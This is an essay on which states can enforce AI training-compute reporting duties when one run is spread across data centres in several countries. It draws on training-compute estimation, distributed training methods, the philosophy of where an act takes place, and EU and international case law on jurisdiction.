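# Where a Distributed AI Training Run Takes Place in Law, and Who Can Enforce a Duty to Report It

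## Distributed training, compute thresholds and the kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is the legal power of a state, or of its courts and regulators, over a person or an event, and it often depends on place. A court can hear a case about a car crash because the crash happened in its district, and a police force can arrest a suspect who is on its side of a border. Place is harder to apply to the training of large artificial intelligence (AI) models, because developers now spread the computation for a single model over several distant data centres, possibly in different states or countries. Some governments require developers to report on models that took more than a set amount of computation to train. When a developer fails to report, it is unclear which government can act against it, or how much the location of the machines should matter.

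### Training compute and why laws count it

A training run is the computation that uses data to set an AI model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model is trained on text that software has split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

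Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and each such step is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is a different quantity. For most language models a short formula gives the total closely enough:

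C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Passing the error back through the model to find how each weight should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. Each token therefore takes 6N operations, and D tokens take 6ND. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would use 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

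This is an approximation. For models that use only part of their weights for each token, N counts only the active ones. The formula also ignores the extra computation that very long texts require. The error is often small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06×10^25 from a fuller calculation. A developer can also estimate the total from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission (2025), in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Neither total depends on where the training takes place. The formula gives the same result for one building as for ten, and a developer that counts hardware site by site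 then adds up the results.

Legislators use training compute as a filter by setting a compute threshold, the amount above which a law imposes duties. They want early reports from the few developers whose models might be dangerous, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Training compute is known by then, since developers plan such an expensive input in advance. It also roughly tracks capability, because models with more training compute make fewer prediction errors, in a regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws. An outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, could check the figure without seeing the model's design, and the expense keeps universities and small firms out of scope. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10^26.

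A compute threshold is a crude filter. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Many of the techniques that developers apply after the main training run improve a model as much as using five times the compute would, and a few as much as using twenty times would. The article therefore treats a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny and says legislators must keep updating it. A newsletter essay, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, is more critical. It argues that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold starts to cover small firms, but if legislators raise it to exempt them, it misses small models that match the large ones of a year or two earlier. A legislature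 that decides compute is worth counting despite this objection must still determine whose training runs it has the power to count.

### One run at several sites

Electricity is a main reason for spreading a training run across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, a level that would supply around 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can deliver that much power to one campus. Several smaller data centres can share the load if their chips can work on the same model without constantly exchanging data.

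Data parallelism makes this possible. Every site gets a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. It trains its copy for a fixed number of steps and then sends the change in its weights to a central hub. The hub averages the changes from all the sites, updates the shared model and sends the new version back for the next round. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulates this cycle with four sites and one hub. In conventional training the chips exchange updates at every step, which in practice ties them to one data centre. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from Google DeepMind, leaves many steps between exchanges, and Kryś and colleagues report that methods of this kind often cut the need for synchronisation by up to a factor of 500. After the first merge, the copy at each site reflects data that other sites processed, and the run ends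 with a single set of weights.

Large developers already train models across several data centres, though few details are public. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were both trained in more than one data centre, and neither company has said how far apart the data centres were. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can more or less supply. That model is small by current standards, and the run stayed inside one country. For larger and more widely spread runs, there are only estimates and company statements. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, judged a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites and 4,800 km of fibre to be technically feasible. *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, quotes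 Scott Guthrie of Microsoft telling a 2025 audience that the company can combine data centres around the world over its own network and train across several regions at once.

Sites can also join and leave during a run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the hub merges without waiting for every group of chips. In one experiment, four groups ran throughout and between one and twelve more joined at intervals, to imitate spare capacity that comes and goes with day and night. Total compute stayed the same. With twelve extra groups, the run took 62% as long, and the model's average score on text tests was almost unchanged (60.7 against 60.6). The method therefore tolerates a changing set of sites, but the experiment did not test a run that moves entirely from country to country, because the day-night pattern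 was simulated and the four base groups were always available.

All of this is distributed training: one run at several physically distant sites, coordinated by one organisation. In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute the machines, often over the ordinary internet, and possibly nobody is in charge. Kryś and colleagues urge policymakers to distinguish the two because the terms are used inconsistently. Hyperdimensional and Epoch AI, for example, both use "decentralized" for runs that a single company directs. The startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, Epoch AI estimates that such efforts are growing about twentyfold a year, but doubts that they will gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. The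 distinction is basic to a reporting law because a distributed run has a developer, the organisation that decides on the run and directs it, so a regulator knows whom to contact. A fully decentralised run might have no developer, which is a separate and harder problem.

### What jurisdiction consists of

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make its law apply to a person or an act. For example, Sweden can set a speed limit on Swedish roads that binds Danish visitors as well as Swedes. Adjudicative jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a case, as when a court in Malmö hears a pedestrian's claim against a Danish driver who has since gone home. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance, and a state can normally use it only on its own territory. Swedish police can impound the driver's car while it is in Malmö, but they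 cannot go to Copenhagen to seize it.

A state can apply its law to a case only if some fact, called a connecting factor, ties the case to that state. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centres outside the United States, sets out the principles most relevant to computing, citing the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an American legal reference work. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its own soil, so French theft law covers a tourist who steals a wallet in Paris. The effects principle extends this to conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects inside the territory. American competition law, for example, can apply to companies that meet abroad to fix the price of goods they sell to American buyers. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they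 act, so France can prosecute a French citizen for a killing in Brazil.

These principles overlap, so several states can have a valid claim over the same event. Richardson and colleagues also warn against confusing a claim with control. A government that asserts jurisdiction over a data centre may be unable to obtain its records or restrict what it does. That depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

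### A run in Texas, Sweden and Japan

Suppose a developer established in Paris, with revenue above $500 million, trains one model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Data centres in Texas carry out 40% of the computation (4.8×10^25 FLOP), data centres in Sweden 35% (4.2×10^25) and data centres in Japan 25% (3.0×10^25). The developer offers the model in the EU, California and New York. In a variant, software moves the work between the sites hour by hour, depending on where power and chips are free, and nobody can tell in advance which site will do which part.

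The revenue figure matters because some laws combine a compute threshold with a minimum company size. So does the split, since the whole run exceeds 10^26 FLOP but no single site does.

This run could lead to several kinds of legal proceeding, each of which would raise the question of where it took place. A Swedish publisher might sue the developer, alleging that the run copied its books and caused it a loss. In a private claim for harm like this, the court must decide whether the harm, or the event that caused it, happened somewhere that gives the court power to hear the case. A prosecutor in Texas might charge an engineer with using stolen passwords to get into the machines. The prosecutor must show that the criminal law in question covers the conduct and, as American courts require, bring the charge in a proper venue, meaning a district where the case may be tried.

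Or a regulator might act because the developer never filed a report. It has to establish that the law covers the developer and that it can make the developer comply, but it doesn't need to find a victim or show that the model did any damage. The European Commission, for example, lists requests for information, model evaluations and fines among its powers. Courts have much more experience deciding where a harm or crime took place than where a failure to report did, and the rule they use for a publisher's lawsuit may not suit a regulator.

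Still, a developer facing a fine could borrow from those older cases and argue as follows.

1. A reporting duty binds a developer only if the harmful act has a definite place in the territory of the state that imposes the duty.
2. A distributed run has no such place.
3. So the duty cannot be enforced against the developer of a distributed run.

The first premise rests on the territorial principle and on the fairness of letting a company know in advance which authority it must answer to. In support of the second, the developer would point out that Texas did the largest share of the work, but less than half, that every merge combined results from all the sites, and that in the hour-by-hour variant even the division of work was unsettled until the run was over. The conclusion follows from the premises, since no regulator can enforce a duty that does not bind, so anyone who rejects the conclusion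 has to reject a premise.

A better-known worry about distributed training is that a developer could cut a run into pieces small enough to stay below a threshold at any one facility. Hyperdimensional points out this possibility, and Kryś and colleagues call the practice compute structuring. A data-centre operator in Texas that could see only its own machines would see 4.8×10^25 FLOP and might conclude that no run exceeded 10^26. Better records or shared information could ease this problem of detection. The argument about place does not depend on it and would hold even with perfect information. The Paris developer could publish a complete log of its run, with every operation assigned to a site and an hour, and admit that it had filed no report. If both premises are true, the European Commission, California and New York would still have no power to penalise it.

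## Which part of a training run is the act

The Paris developer's log would show where every operation took place, but a judge who read it would still not know where the developer acted. A training run consists of many events in different places, and "where did it happen?" has no answer until someone decides which event "it" refers to. The example offers four candidates:

- The decision to launch. Suppose managers approve the run in Paris and an engineer there types the command that starts it.
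- The computation at each site, in Texas, Sweden and Japan.
- The merging of the results into one model. If the hub is in Sweden, the averaging happens there, many times over, whatever share of the computation Sweden does. Some designs have no hub: each site receives the others' changes and does the same averaging itself, so the merging happens at all three.
- The later harm. The Swedish publisher might lose sales in Sweden, or a fraudster might use the finished model against a victim in Ireland.

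Two lawyers can agree on everything in the log and still disagree about where the training run took place. One who treats the decision as the act will say France, and one who treats the harm as the act may say Ireland.

### When a killing has two places

Philosophers have argued over the same problem using killings with one agent and one victim. In an example from Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. She moved her hand, emptied the vial and killed the king, and Davidson counts these as three descriptions of one action, the movement of her hand. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, and in his phrase "the rest is up to nature". We can include more consequences in the description without making the action itself any larger. He holds that every action is a bodily movement, though he uses the term broadly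 enough to cover standing still and making a decision.

This gives an act a definite place. Davidson imagines someone on Earth who poisons a spaceship's water tank. The traveller drinks from it on reaching Mars and dies. Davidson holds that the killing was over when the pouring was, so it happened on Earth, before the traveller died. He accepts that this sounds odd, and explains that people seldom describe an act as a killing until there is a death.

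Judith Jarvis Thomson raised the difficulty in "The Time of a Killing" (1971). If A shoots B at dawn and B dies at dusk, Davidson has to say that A killed B hours before B died. If B staggers over a border in the meantime, he also has to say that A killed B in a country where B was still alive. Thomson instead treats the killing as a longer event that begins with the shooting and ends with the death, so it would take place in both countries. This has an odd consequence too, because if A drops dead just after firing, A is still killing B until dusk.

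In *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, Bennett agrees with Thomson that no short answer to "precisely when did A kill B?" is fully satisfactory. He proposes that A performed one act, at dawn, which was a shooting then and became a killing at dusk, when B died. An act can therefore gain a new description without a change in its time or, presumably, its place.

Davidson later revised his own account. His new example is Arthur, who puts a bomb on an aeroplane that later blows up. Arthur's action still has one time and place, when and where he planted the bomb. But the sentence "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane" describes two events, something Arthur did and the destruction it caused, so a full answer to "when?" or "where?" has to cover both. Davidson applies this to the real prosecution of a man named Thomas, who fought with another passenger, Humphries, on an Irish ship about fifteen miles off the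 Welsh coast. Humphries went overboard and was lost. Thomas argued that an Irish court could not try him for manslaughter because the death had not occurred on the ship. Davidson replies that the unlawful act happened on board and the death in the sea, so the question of where "it" happened is ambiguous. He thinks the court was right to reject Thomas's argument, because the death makes the act manslaughter without being part of the act.

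The legal philosopher Michael Moore brought this debate into criminal law. His *Act and Crime* (1993, reissued 2010) defends the view that human actions are only bodily movements caused by the will. *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?*, a symposium article on the book, applies this view to a shooting. The only act is the movement of the finger, and the prosecution must also prove that the right intention lay behind the movement and that the movement caused the death. In his reply to critics, *More on 'Act and Crime'* (1994), Moore includes jurisdiction among the doctrines that require a court to find where an action took place, and he expects the metaphysics of action to supply the answer. On this view, a killing happens where the killer moved, and only its result occurs in the state where the victim fell.

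Moore's critics objected to this position in two ways. Goldman, in *Action and Crime* (1994), argues that there is more than one act. Suppose Ned's piano playing sends Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly in another room. His playing woke Molly, but his putting Dolly to sleep did not. Because the two had different effects, Goldman concludes that they are separate, though closely related, acts. On this view, firing a gun and killing someone are also separate acts, so they could happen in different places.

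Bernard Williams and Samuel Freeman objected to using metaphysics at all, because criminal law has its own purposes. Moore concedes this for one doctrine, the rule against punishing a person twice for the same offence. There he counts wrongs instead of bodily movements, because the rule exists to keep punishment in proportion to what the offender deserves. The same reasoning seems to apply to jurisdiction. Rules about the place of a crime divide cases among courts, and where somebody's finger was may have little to do with how to divide them sensibly.

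### A shot across a state line

In *State v. William Hall and John Dockery* (1894), the Supreme Court of North Carolina had to decide whether a killing takes place where the shooter fires or where the bullet hits. Hall shot and killed Andrew Bryson in July 1892 on a ridge that forms the border with Tennessee. According to *A Year-Round Guide to Franklin and Nantahala* in *Our State* magazine, footprints and the position of the body indicated that Hall was in North Carolina and Bryson was in Tennessee. The defendants asked the trial judge to tell the jury to acquit if Bryson had been in Tennessee when the bullet hit him. The judge refused, and the jury convicted Hall of murder and Dockery as his accessory.

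The Supreme Court held that the judge should have given the instruction. It reasoned that one state cannot punish crimes committed against another. If the fatal blow and the death both occur in one state, murder at common law (the law that judges had built up from earlier cases) is complete there, and only that state's courts can try it. Bryson had died in Tennessee, so the appeal turned on where Hall had struck the blow. The court placed the blow where the bullet landed, because the law treats a person who sets a force in motion as going with it to the point where it takes effect. It cited an English case in which someone on shore shot a man in the sea, and the judges treated the killing as a crime at sea. It also cited a Georgia case in which a man in South Carolina fired across the border and missed. He was guilty in Georgia because the bullet hit water on the Georgia side.

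North Carolina had a statute for people assaulted in the state who died outside it. The court read "assault" to mean the injury, which Bryson had suffered in Tennessee. It found no shared jurisdiction at common law either, but added that the legislature could decide which acts inside North Carolina were crimes. The legislature later closed the gap in the law, according to The State's *One of the Most Unusual Cases Ever Tried in Court* (1948).

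Moore's view gives the opposite answer, since Hall moved his finger in North Carolina. Thomson's longer event would span both states. Davidson's revised account fits the case best, because it describes a firing in one state and a death in the other and leaves the choice between them open. The court made that choice by applying the common law's definition of murder and treating Hall as if he had travelled with his bullet. Stimson's *Conflict of Criminal Laws* describes a split in the cases, with some courts applying the law of the place where the accused acted and others the law of the place where the effect occurred. Better evidence would not have resolved that split, because in *Hall* it was clear where both men had stood.

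### A collision on the high seas

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, allowed both the place of an act and the place of its effects to count. In 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* in international waters. The Turkish ship sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine for involuntary manslaughter. France objected that only French courts could try Demons, since any negligence had occurred on a French ship.

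The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court treated each ship as the territory of the state whose flag it flew. It observed that courts in many countries, including France, regard an offence as committed on their own territory if one of its elements, and especially its effects, occurred there. The deaths had occurred on the Turkish ship, and the court knew of no rule of international law that required Turkey to ignore them. It called the negligence and its effects "legally, entirely inseparable", because there would be no offence without both. Each state could therefore prosecute the whole incident.

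Lawyers need to use *Lotus* with care. Serdy (2026) says that the judgment now meets near-universal disapproval. It broadly asserts that states may apply their laws to conduct abroad unless some rule forbids it, an idea that Judge Loder, dissenting, rejected. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has since reversed the result for collisions, so that only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own state may prosecute. The narrower idea, that one offence can take place in two states, has lasted better. The United States Institute of Peace's model criminal code (USIP 2007) provides that the place of an offence may be both where the offender acted and where the consequences occurred.

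That idea does not depend on Thomson's view of acts, although the word "inseparable" suggests that view. Davidson would say that the deaths were part of the definition of the offence but not of what Demons did on his ship. He would still find two events in two places, and a legal rule could base jurisdiction on either or both.

### The same views applied to the run

For Davidson and Moore, the developer's act consists of what its people physically did. If the engineer typed the command in Paris, the act happened in Paris, and the chips' work is a consequence, like the poison's journey. The same is true in the hourly variant, because the software's transfer of work between sites is also a consequence of the command. The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach to online advertising in *Wintersteiger* (2012), where it looked to the place where the advertiser made its decision.

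A company has no body of its own. A large run can last for months, during which engineers adjust it and technicians replace broken chips, so the view produces hundreds of acts in several countries. If only the first command counts, a developer could change the answer by sending one engineer abroad for a day. The managers' approval can be just as hard to place. Davidson locates a decision where the person who makes it is, but five managers on a video call may be in five countries. A law that relies on the place of decision will probably need a simple rule, such as treating the company's headquarters as that place.

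On Thomson's approach, the developer's harming of the publisher starts with the command in Paris, continues through the work in Texas, Sweden and Japan, and ends with the lost sales, so it takes place in all of those locations. No such event exists until some harm occurs, so this approach is a poor basis for a law that requires reports beforehand.

Bennett's idea is more useful here, because a run can also gain a description partway through. If the three sites work at steady rates, the total reaches 10^26 FLOP five-sixths of the way through the run. By then Texas has done 4.0×10^25, Sweden 3.5×10^25 and Japan 2.5×10^25. From that point the developer has used 10^26 FLOP on one model, and all the earlier work counts towards that total. The operation that brought the total to 10^26 may have happened on a chip in Japan, but that gives Japan no special claim, because the same operation would not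 have done so without the work in Texas and Sweden.

Goldman would treat launching the run, training the model and causing the publisher's loss as separate acts, each with its own location. On this view, a lawmaker has to specify which act the law covers. American courts do something similar when they ask where the conduct covered by a statute took place.

*Hall* places a shooting where the bullet strikes, but that rule gives no single answer for a training run. If the act is the engineer's command, it takes effect at the chips in Texas, Sweden and Japan. If it is the finished model, it takes effect wherever the model does harm. Under *Lotus*, this choice is unnecessary because every state that contains an element of the offence has a claim. However, someone still has to define the offence before anyone can list its elements.

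### No place, several places or an unknown place

The developer's argument depends on the claim that a distributed run has no definite place. This could mean that the run happened nowhere, that it happened in several places, or that nobody can find out where it happened. Only the first reading would leave the run without a location, and the technical facts do not support it.

Each operation in the run is a physical change in a particular chip, and every chip is in a building. Davidson places an event at the smallest part of a thing whose change makes up the event, so by his test each operation has a very exact location. The run is the sum of these operations. Davidson also allows events to have scattered parts, such as a war or a chess tournament, so the run can still have a location when its chips are far apart.

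The best case for saying "nowhere" comes from the merging. In its simplest form, the hub updates each weight like this:

w_new = w_old + (Δ_T + Δ_S + Δ_J) / 3

Here Δ_T, Δ_S and Δ_J are the changes that Texas, Sweden and Japan computed for that weight. If they are 0.06, 0.03 and 0, the weight rises by 0.03. The new weight alone does not reveal what each site contributed, and after thousands of rounds the contributions are thoroughly mixed. So it may be impossible to say which site produced a particular ability of the finished model. The mixing does not change where each step took place, though. Texas computed its 0.06 in Texas, and the averaging happened at the hub.

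In the basic case, then, the computation happens in several known places. No place would qualify if the rule required more than half of the computation, only Texas would qualify if it required the largest share, and all three would qualify if any substantial part were enough.

In the hourly variant, nobody can say on Monday where Thursday's work will be done. But the software has to send each piece of work to particular machines, so it could record where each piece was done. If the developer keeps those records, the variant differs from the basic case only in being unpredictable. If the developer deletes them, a regulator may never learn how the work was divided, but the loss of evidence doesn't change where the work took place.

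Unpredictability matters if a law requires a place that the parties could have known in advance. The computation in the hourly variant may not meet that requirement, even with perfect records. The decision in Paris meets it because the developer knew where its managers were. A distributed run therefore has no definite place only if "definite" means single or predictable and the law is concerned with the computation. *Lotus* counts against a general requirement that an offence have a single place.

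California and New York have a different difficulty, because no part of the run takes place in either state. A regulator there needs another connecting factor, such as the developer offering the model to people in the state. The regulator would also need one if the developer had trained the whole model in a single building in Texas.

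## The European test of a definite and identifiable place

Unpredictability would help the Paris developer only if some rule required a place that both sides could have known in advance. European civil procedure comes closest to having such a rule. In *Wintersteiger v Products 4U* (2012), a dispute about an online advertisement for ski equipment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to locate an event that started on a company's server. It refused to use the server because of its "uncertain location" and chose an office, which it called "a definite and identifiable place". A lawyer defending a distributed run would quote both phrases, since three data centres that swap work every hour look even less certain than one server.

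### Two places for one harmful event

The court was interpreting a provision that is now Article 7(2) of the Brussels I Regulation, which determines which EU courts may hear a private lawsuit. The general rule in Article 4 is that a claimant sues in the state where the defendant is domiciled. Article 7 adds alternatives, including one for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence, libel or copyright infringement. A tort claimant may also sue in the courts "for the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur". Article 5(3) of two earlier instruments used almost the same words, and the CJEU applies its rulings on those versions to the current text.

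Those words are ambiguous when a cause and its effect occur in different countries, as in the ECJ's *Bier v Mines de Potasse* (1976). A French mining company discharged salty waste into the Rhine at Mulhouse. A nursery downstream in the Netherlands, which watered its plants from the river, sued in Rotterdam, claiming that the salt damaged the plants and forced it to take expensive precautions. The Rotterdam court declined the case because the discharge had happened in France. On appeal, a court in The Hague asked the ECJ which place counted.

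The ECJ answered that both the place of the causal event, here the discharge, and the place of the damage counted, and that the claimant could choose between them. The court reasoned that the causal event would often occur where the defendant lived, so counting only that place would add little to the general rule that defendants are sued at home. But counting only the place of the damage would sometimes deny claimants a court close to the cause. Either place might have useful evidence.

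This resembles the *Lotus* judgment, which also accepted two places for one incident, but *Lotus* concerned a state's power to punish. Article 7(2) only allocates private claims among courts, and only when the defendant is domiciled in the EU. The Regulation covers civil and commercial matters and excludes administrative ones, so it does not determine how far a regulator's power extends, including whether the European Commission could fine a developer for a missing report. A public body can occasionally sue much as a private claimant would. Sladič (2025), in *The Relevance of Qualified Entities in Apple Nederland Store*, recalls that a British consumer agency obtained a Dutch order in 2008 against a Dutch company that was sending misleading letters and e-mails to people in the UK. The agency had to ask a court for that order, whereas a regulator that imposes a fine uses its own powers.

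The European cases therefore bear on a reporting duty only by analogy. They are still useful because the CJEU has more than once had to decide where an event on a machine took place, and because the Regulation is meant to be fair to defendants. Under its preamble, the rules should be "highly predictable" and people should not be sued in a state that they could not reasonably have foreseen.

### An advertisement on somebody else's server

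Wintersteiger, an Austrian company that makes tools for servicing skis and snowboards, has owned the Austrian trade mark "Wintersteiger" since 1993. Products 4U, a German competitor, sold accessories for Wintersteiger's tools without its authorisation. In December 2008, Products 4U reserved the word "Wintersteiger" as a keyword on google.de, so that anyone who searched for the name there saw an advertisement for Products 4U. It placed no such advertisement on google.at. Wintersteiger sued in Austria, pointing out that Austrians could use the German site too.

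The damage was fairly easy to locate. A national trade mark normally protects its owner only in the country of registration, so the CJEU held that Austrian courts could hear the claim. For the causal event, its reasoning amounts to this:

1. The place of the causal event must be one that makes the competent court foreseeable.
2. The causal event is the advertiser's own act of setting the display process in motion. It is not the appearance of the advertisement on a screen.
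3. The process ultimately starts on the search company's server, but the location of that server is uncertain, so it does not make the court foreseeable.
4. The advertiser's establishment is definite and identifiable for both parties, and using it is likely to make evidence easier to gather.
5. The advertiser's establishment therefore counts as the place where it decided to activate the process.

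The conclusion is a legal presumption. The CJEU did not ask where the employee who reserved the keyword was sitting, or whether anyone had tried to find the server. It rejected the server's location as a basis for jurisdiction, without denying that the server had one, and used another place instead. The choice had little practical effect, because Wintersteiger could already sue in Austria, where it held the trade mark, and in Germany, where Products 4U was established. This is the duplication the court in *Bier* had wanted to avoid.

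The CJEU applied the same reasoning in *Hejduk v EnergieAgentur* (2015). Hejduk, a photographer in Vienna, had allowed an architect to show her pictures of his buildings at a conference. The organiser, an agency based in Düsseldorf, later put the pictures on its website without her consent, and she sued in Vienna. The court treated the activation of the pictures' technical display as the causal event and located it only at the agency's seat, because "that is where the company took and carried out the decision".

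With the words "carried out", the CJEU went further than in its earlier judgment, which had located only the decision at the advertiser's establishment. The pictures must have been stored on some machine, possibly far from Düsseldorf, but the court did not mention one. It treated putting them online as something the agency did from its own premises.

### The same steps applied to data centres

A developer resembles the advertiser in some respects. It decides on the run and gives the instructions, and if it rents its machines, the data-centre operator is in roughly Google's position. On the court's reasoning, the developer would be the one that acts. The comparison is weaker if the developer owns its data centres, because its own technicians and machines do the work there. A claimant could argue more plausibly that the developer also acts at the data centres.

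The argument from uncertainty about the server's location is harder to apply to a training run. Products 4U used whatever machines Google provided and had no evident reason to know where those machines were. A developer that needs over 100 megawatts has to arrange for the power beforehand, so it normally knows its sites and has often chosen them. Even in the hourly variant, the Paris developer knows the list of sites.

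The claimant may know much less than the developer. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a passer-by cannot tell which model the chips inside are training. The CJEU wanted a place that both sides could identify, so a secret site might fail its test even if the developer had picked the site two years earlier. That result makes more sense if the test is meant to help claimants know where to sue, as well as to protect defendants from surprise.

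The location of the evidence might favour the data centres, since each site trains on its own share of the data. If the run used 200 of the Swedish publisher's books, once each, and the software assigned them at random in proportion to each site's share of the computation, about 80 would go to Texas, 70 to Sweden and 50 to Japan. A court that wanted to inspect the copies would have to look in all three places if each site stored only its own share. The e-mails in which managers approved the use of the books would more likely be in Paris, or at least accessible to staff there. Which place has the better evidence therefore depends on whether the dispute is about the copying or about what the managers knew.

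A further weakness is that a company can choose its establishment for convenience. It might register in Ireland for tax reasons while its managers work in Paris, and the two judgments would then support different places. *Wintersteiger* relied on the establishment because both parties can identify it, which favours the registered office, since anyone can look it up. *Hejduk* relied on the seat because the company made its decision there, which favours Paris. The general rule on domicile reduces the problem, since the Regulation treats a company as domiciled at its registered seat, its central administration or its principal place of business. A claimant could therefore sue the company in Ireland or France wherever the causal event is held to have occurred, and a developer could not avoid the French courts by moving its registered office alone.

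Several offices may also decide together. The Paris headquarters might approve the budget while researchers in Zurich set the training plan and engineers in London start the run and adjust it for four months. There would then be no single place where the company "took and carried out" the decision. A court could still pick the headquarters, as the CJEU was willing to presume a place of decision for Products 4U. That would be predictable, but it would weaken the reason for Article 7(2), which departs from the general rule because the court at the chosen place has an especially close connection to the dispute. The court at a headquarters that only approved the budget may not have that connection.

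The reasoning works worst for a decentralised run. If hundreds of people lend machines to a project that nobody directs, each has decided only to contribute, and the European cases do not provide an establishment where someone decided on the whole run. A court could locate each contribution at the contributor's home, but a claimant would then have to pursue hundreds of small defendants. The court might also look for whoever published the software and invited people to join. If a startup such as Prime Intellect directed the run, a court could treat one of its offices as the place of decision.

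### Where non-physical damage occurs

A claimant who cannot or does not want to use the place of the causal event may still rely on the place of the damage. In *Bier*, that place was easy to identify because the salt reached particular plants. *Jurisdiction in tort claims for non-physical harm under Brussels 2012, Article 7(2)* (2018) points out that the place is less clear when the harm is a purely financial loss, a damaged reputation or an infringed copyright. The CJEU limits the possibilities by counting only the initial damage. A company that suffers a loss in Spain cannot sue in Sweden merely because the loss later appears in its Swedish accounts.

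For harm to reputation, the CJEU drew on a rule for printed newspapers. A person libelled in a paper sold in several countries could sue for all the harm where the publisher was established, or sue in each country of sale for the harm done there. *eDate Advertising and MGN* (2011) concerned web pages. A German man convicted of murder objected to an Austrian site that named him, and the French actor Olivier Martinez sued over a story on the *Sunday Mirror* website. The court observed that people everywhere can read a web page at once, and that the share of readers in one country cannot always be measured. It therefore also allowed victims to sue for all the harm where they have their centre of interests, usually the country where they live.

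The CJEU considered this foreseeable because a publisher can know whom its story is about. That argument is weaker for AI models. If a chatbot falsely accuses a dentist in Malmö of a crime, the developer could hardly have known during training that the model would name her. A court could still say that the developer should expect claims from any country where it offers the model, but that is a different reason from the one in the judgment.

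When a court cannot identify a claimant's centre of interests, the claimant cannot recover all the damage in one court on that basis, but can still sue in each country for the damage suffered there. The CJEU confirmed this in *Gtflix Tv* (2021), in which a Czech film company sued a Hungarian competitor in France over online comments. French courts could award compensation for damage in France because people there could read the comments, even though neither company was based there.

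The CJEU has not extended the centre of interests test to intellectual property. A trade mark owner can sue in the country where the mark is registered, as Wintersteiger did. In Hejduk's copyright case, the Advocate General, who advises the court, described the damage as "delocalised" and doubted that the online spread of photographs could be tied to particular territories. The CJEU still located damage in Austria, because Austria protected her copyright and people there could open the website. The Vienna court could therefore hear the claim, even if the site was not aimed at Austrians, but it could award compensation only for the damage in Austria.

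### An online shop the size of the Netherlands

On 2 December 2025, the CJEU went further in a case about Apple's App Store, C-34/24. Two Dutch foundations had sued Apple in Amsterdam on behalf of people who bought apps in the Dutch version of the store. They alleged that Apple charged app developers an excessive commission of 30% and that buyers paid for it through higher prices. Apple replied that no harmful event had occurred in Amsterdam, and that the court could at most deal with purchases made there.

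Apple's objection had some merit because Article 7(2) selects a particular local court as well as a country. In earlier price-fixing cases, that was the court where the victim bought the goods or, if it bought them in several places, where it had its registered office. Applying this approach to the App Store could have divided the case among all eleven Dutch court districts. Crofts (2025) reported in *Apple can face app-store consumer claims in Dutch courts, legal opinion says* that the Advocate General thought a group action in Amsterdam could represent only consumers from that region.

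The CJEU (2025) disagreed in paragraphs 60 to 68 of its judgment. It said that courts must adapt the older tests because they do not fit an online platform with an indefinite number of buyers not yet identified (paragraphs 60 and 61). The court considered that the "virtual space" of the store corresponded to the whole territory of the Netherlands, because Apple had designed the store for the Dutch market, offered apps in Dutch and directed users there if their Apple accounts were linked to the Netherlands (paragraph 62). If a user with a Dutch account bought an app while on holiday in Spain, the damage could still occur in the Netherlands.

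Unlike the claimant in an earlier cartel case, the foundations had not collected claims from named victims. Dutch law gave them their own right to defend a defined group, and the outcome would bind members in the Netherlands who did not opt out. The CJEU concluded that the Amsterdam court did not have to work out where any member had suffered a loss (paragraphs 63 to 66). It rejected Apple's argument that Article 7(2) cannot apply if nobody can locate each victim's damage (paragraph 67). The relevant place was a "well-defined geographical area", the territory of the affected market. Any Dutch court competent to hear this kind of group action could therefore hear all of it (paragraph 68).

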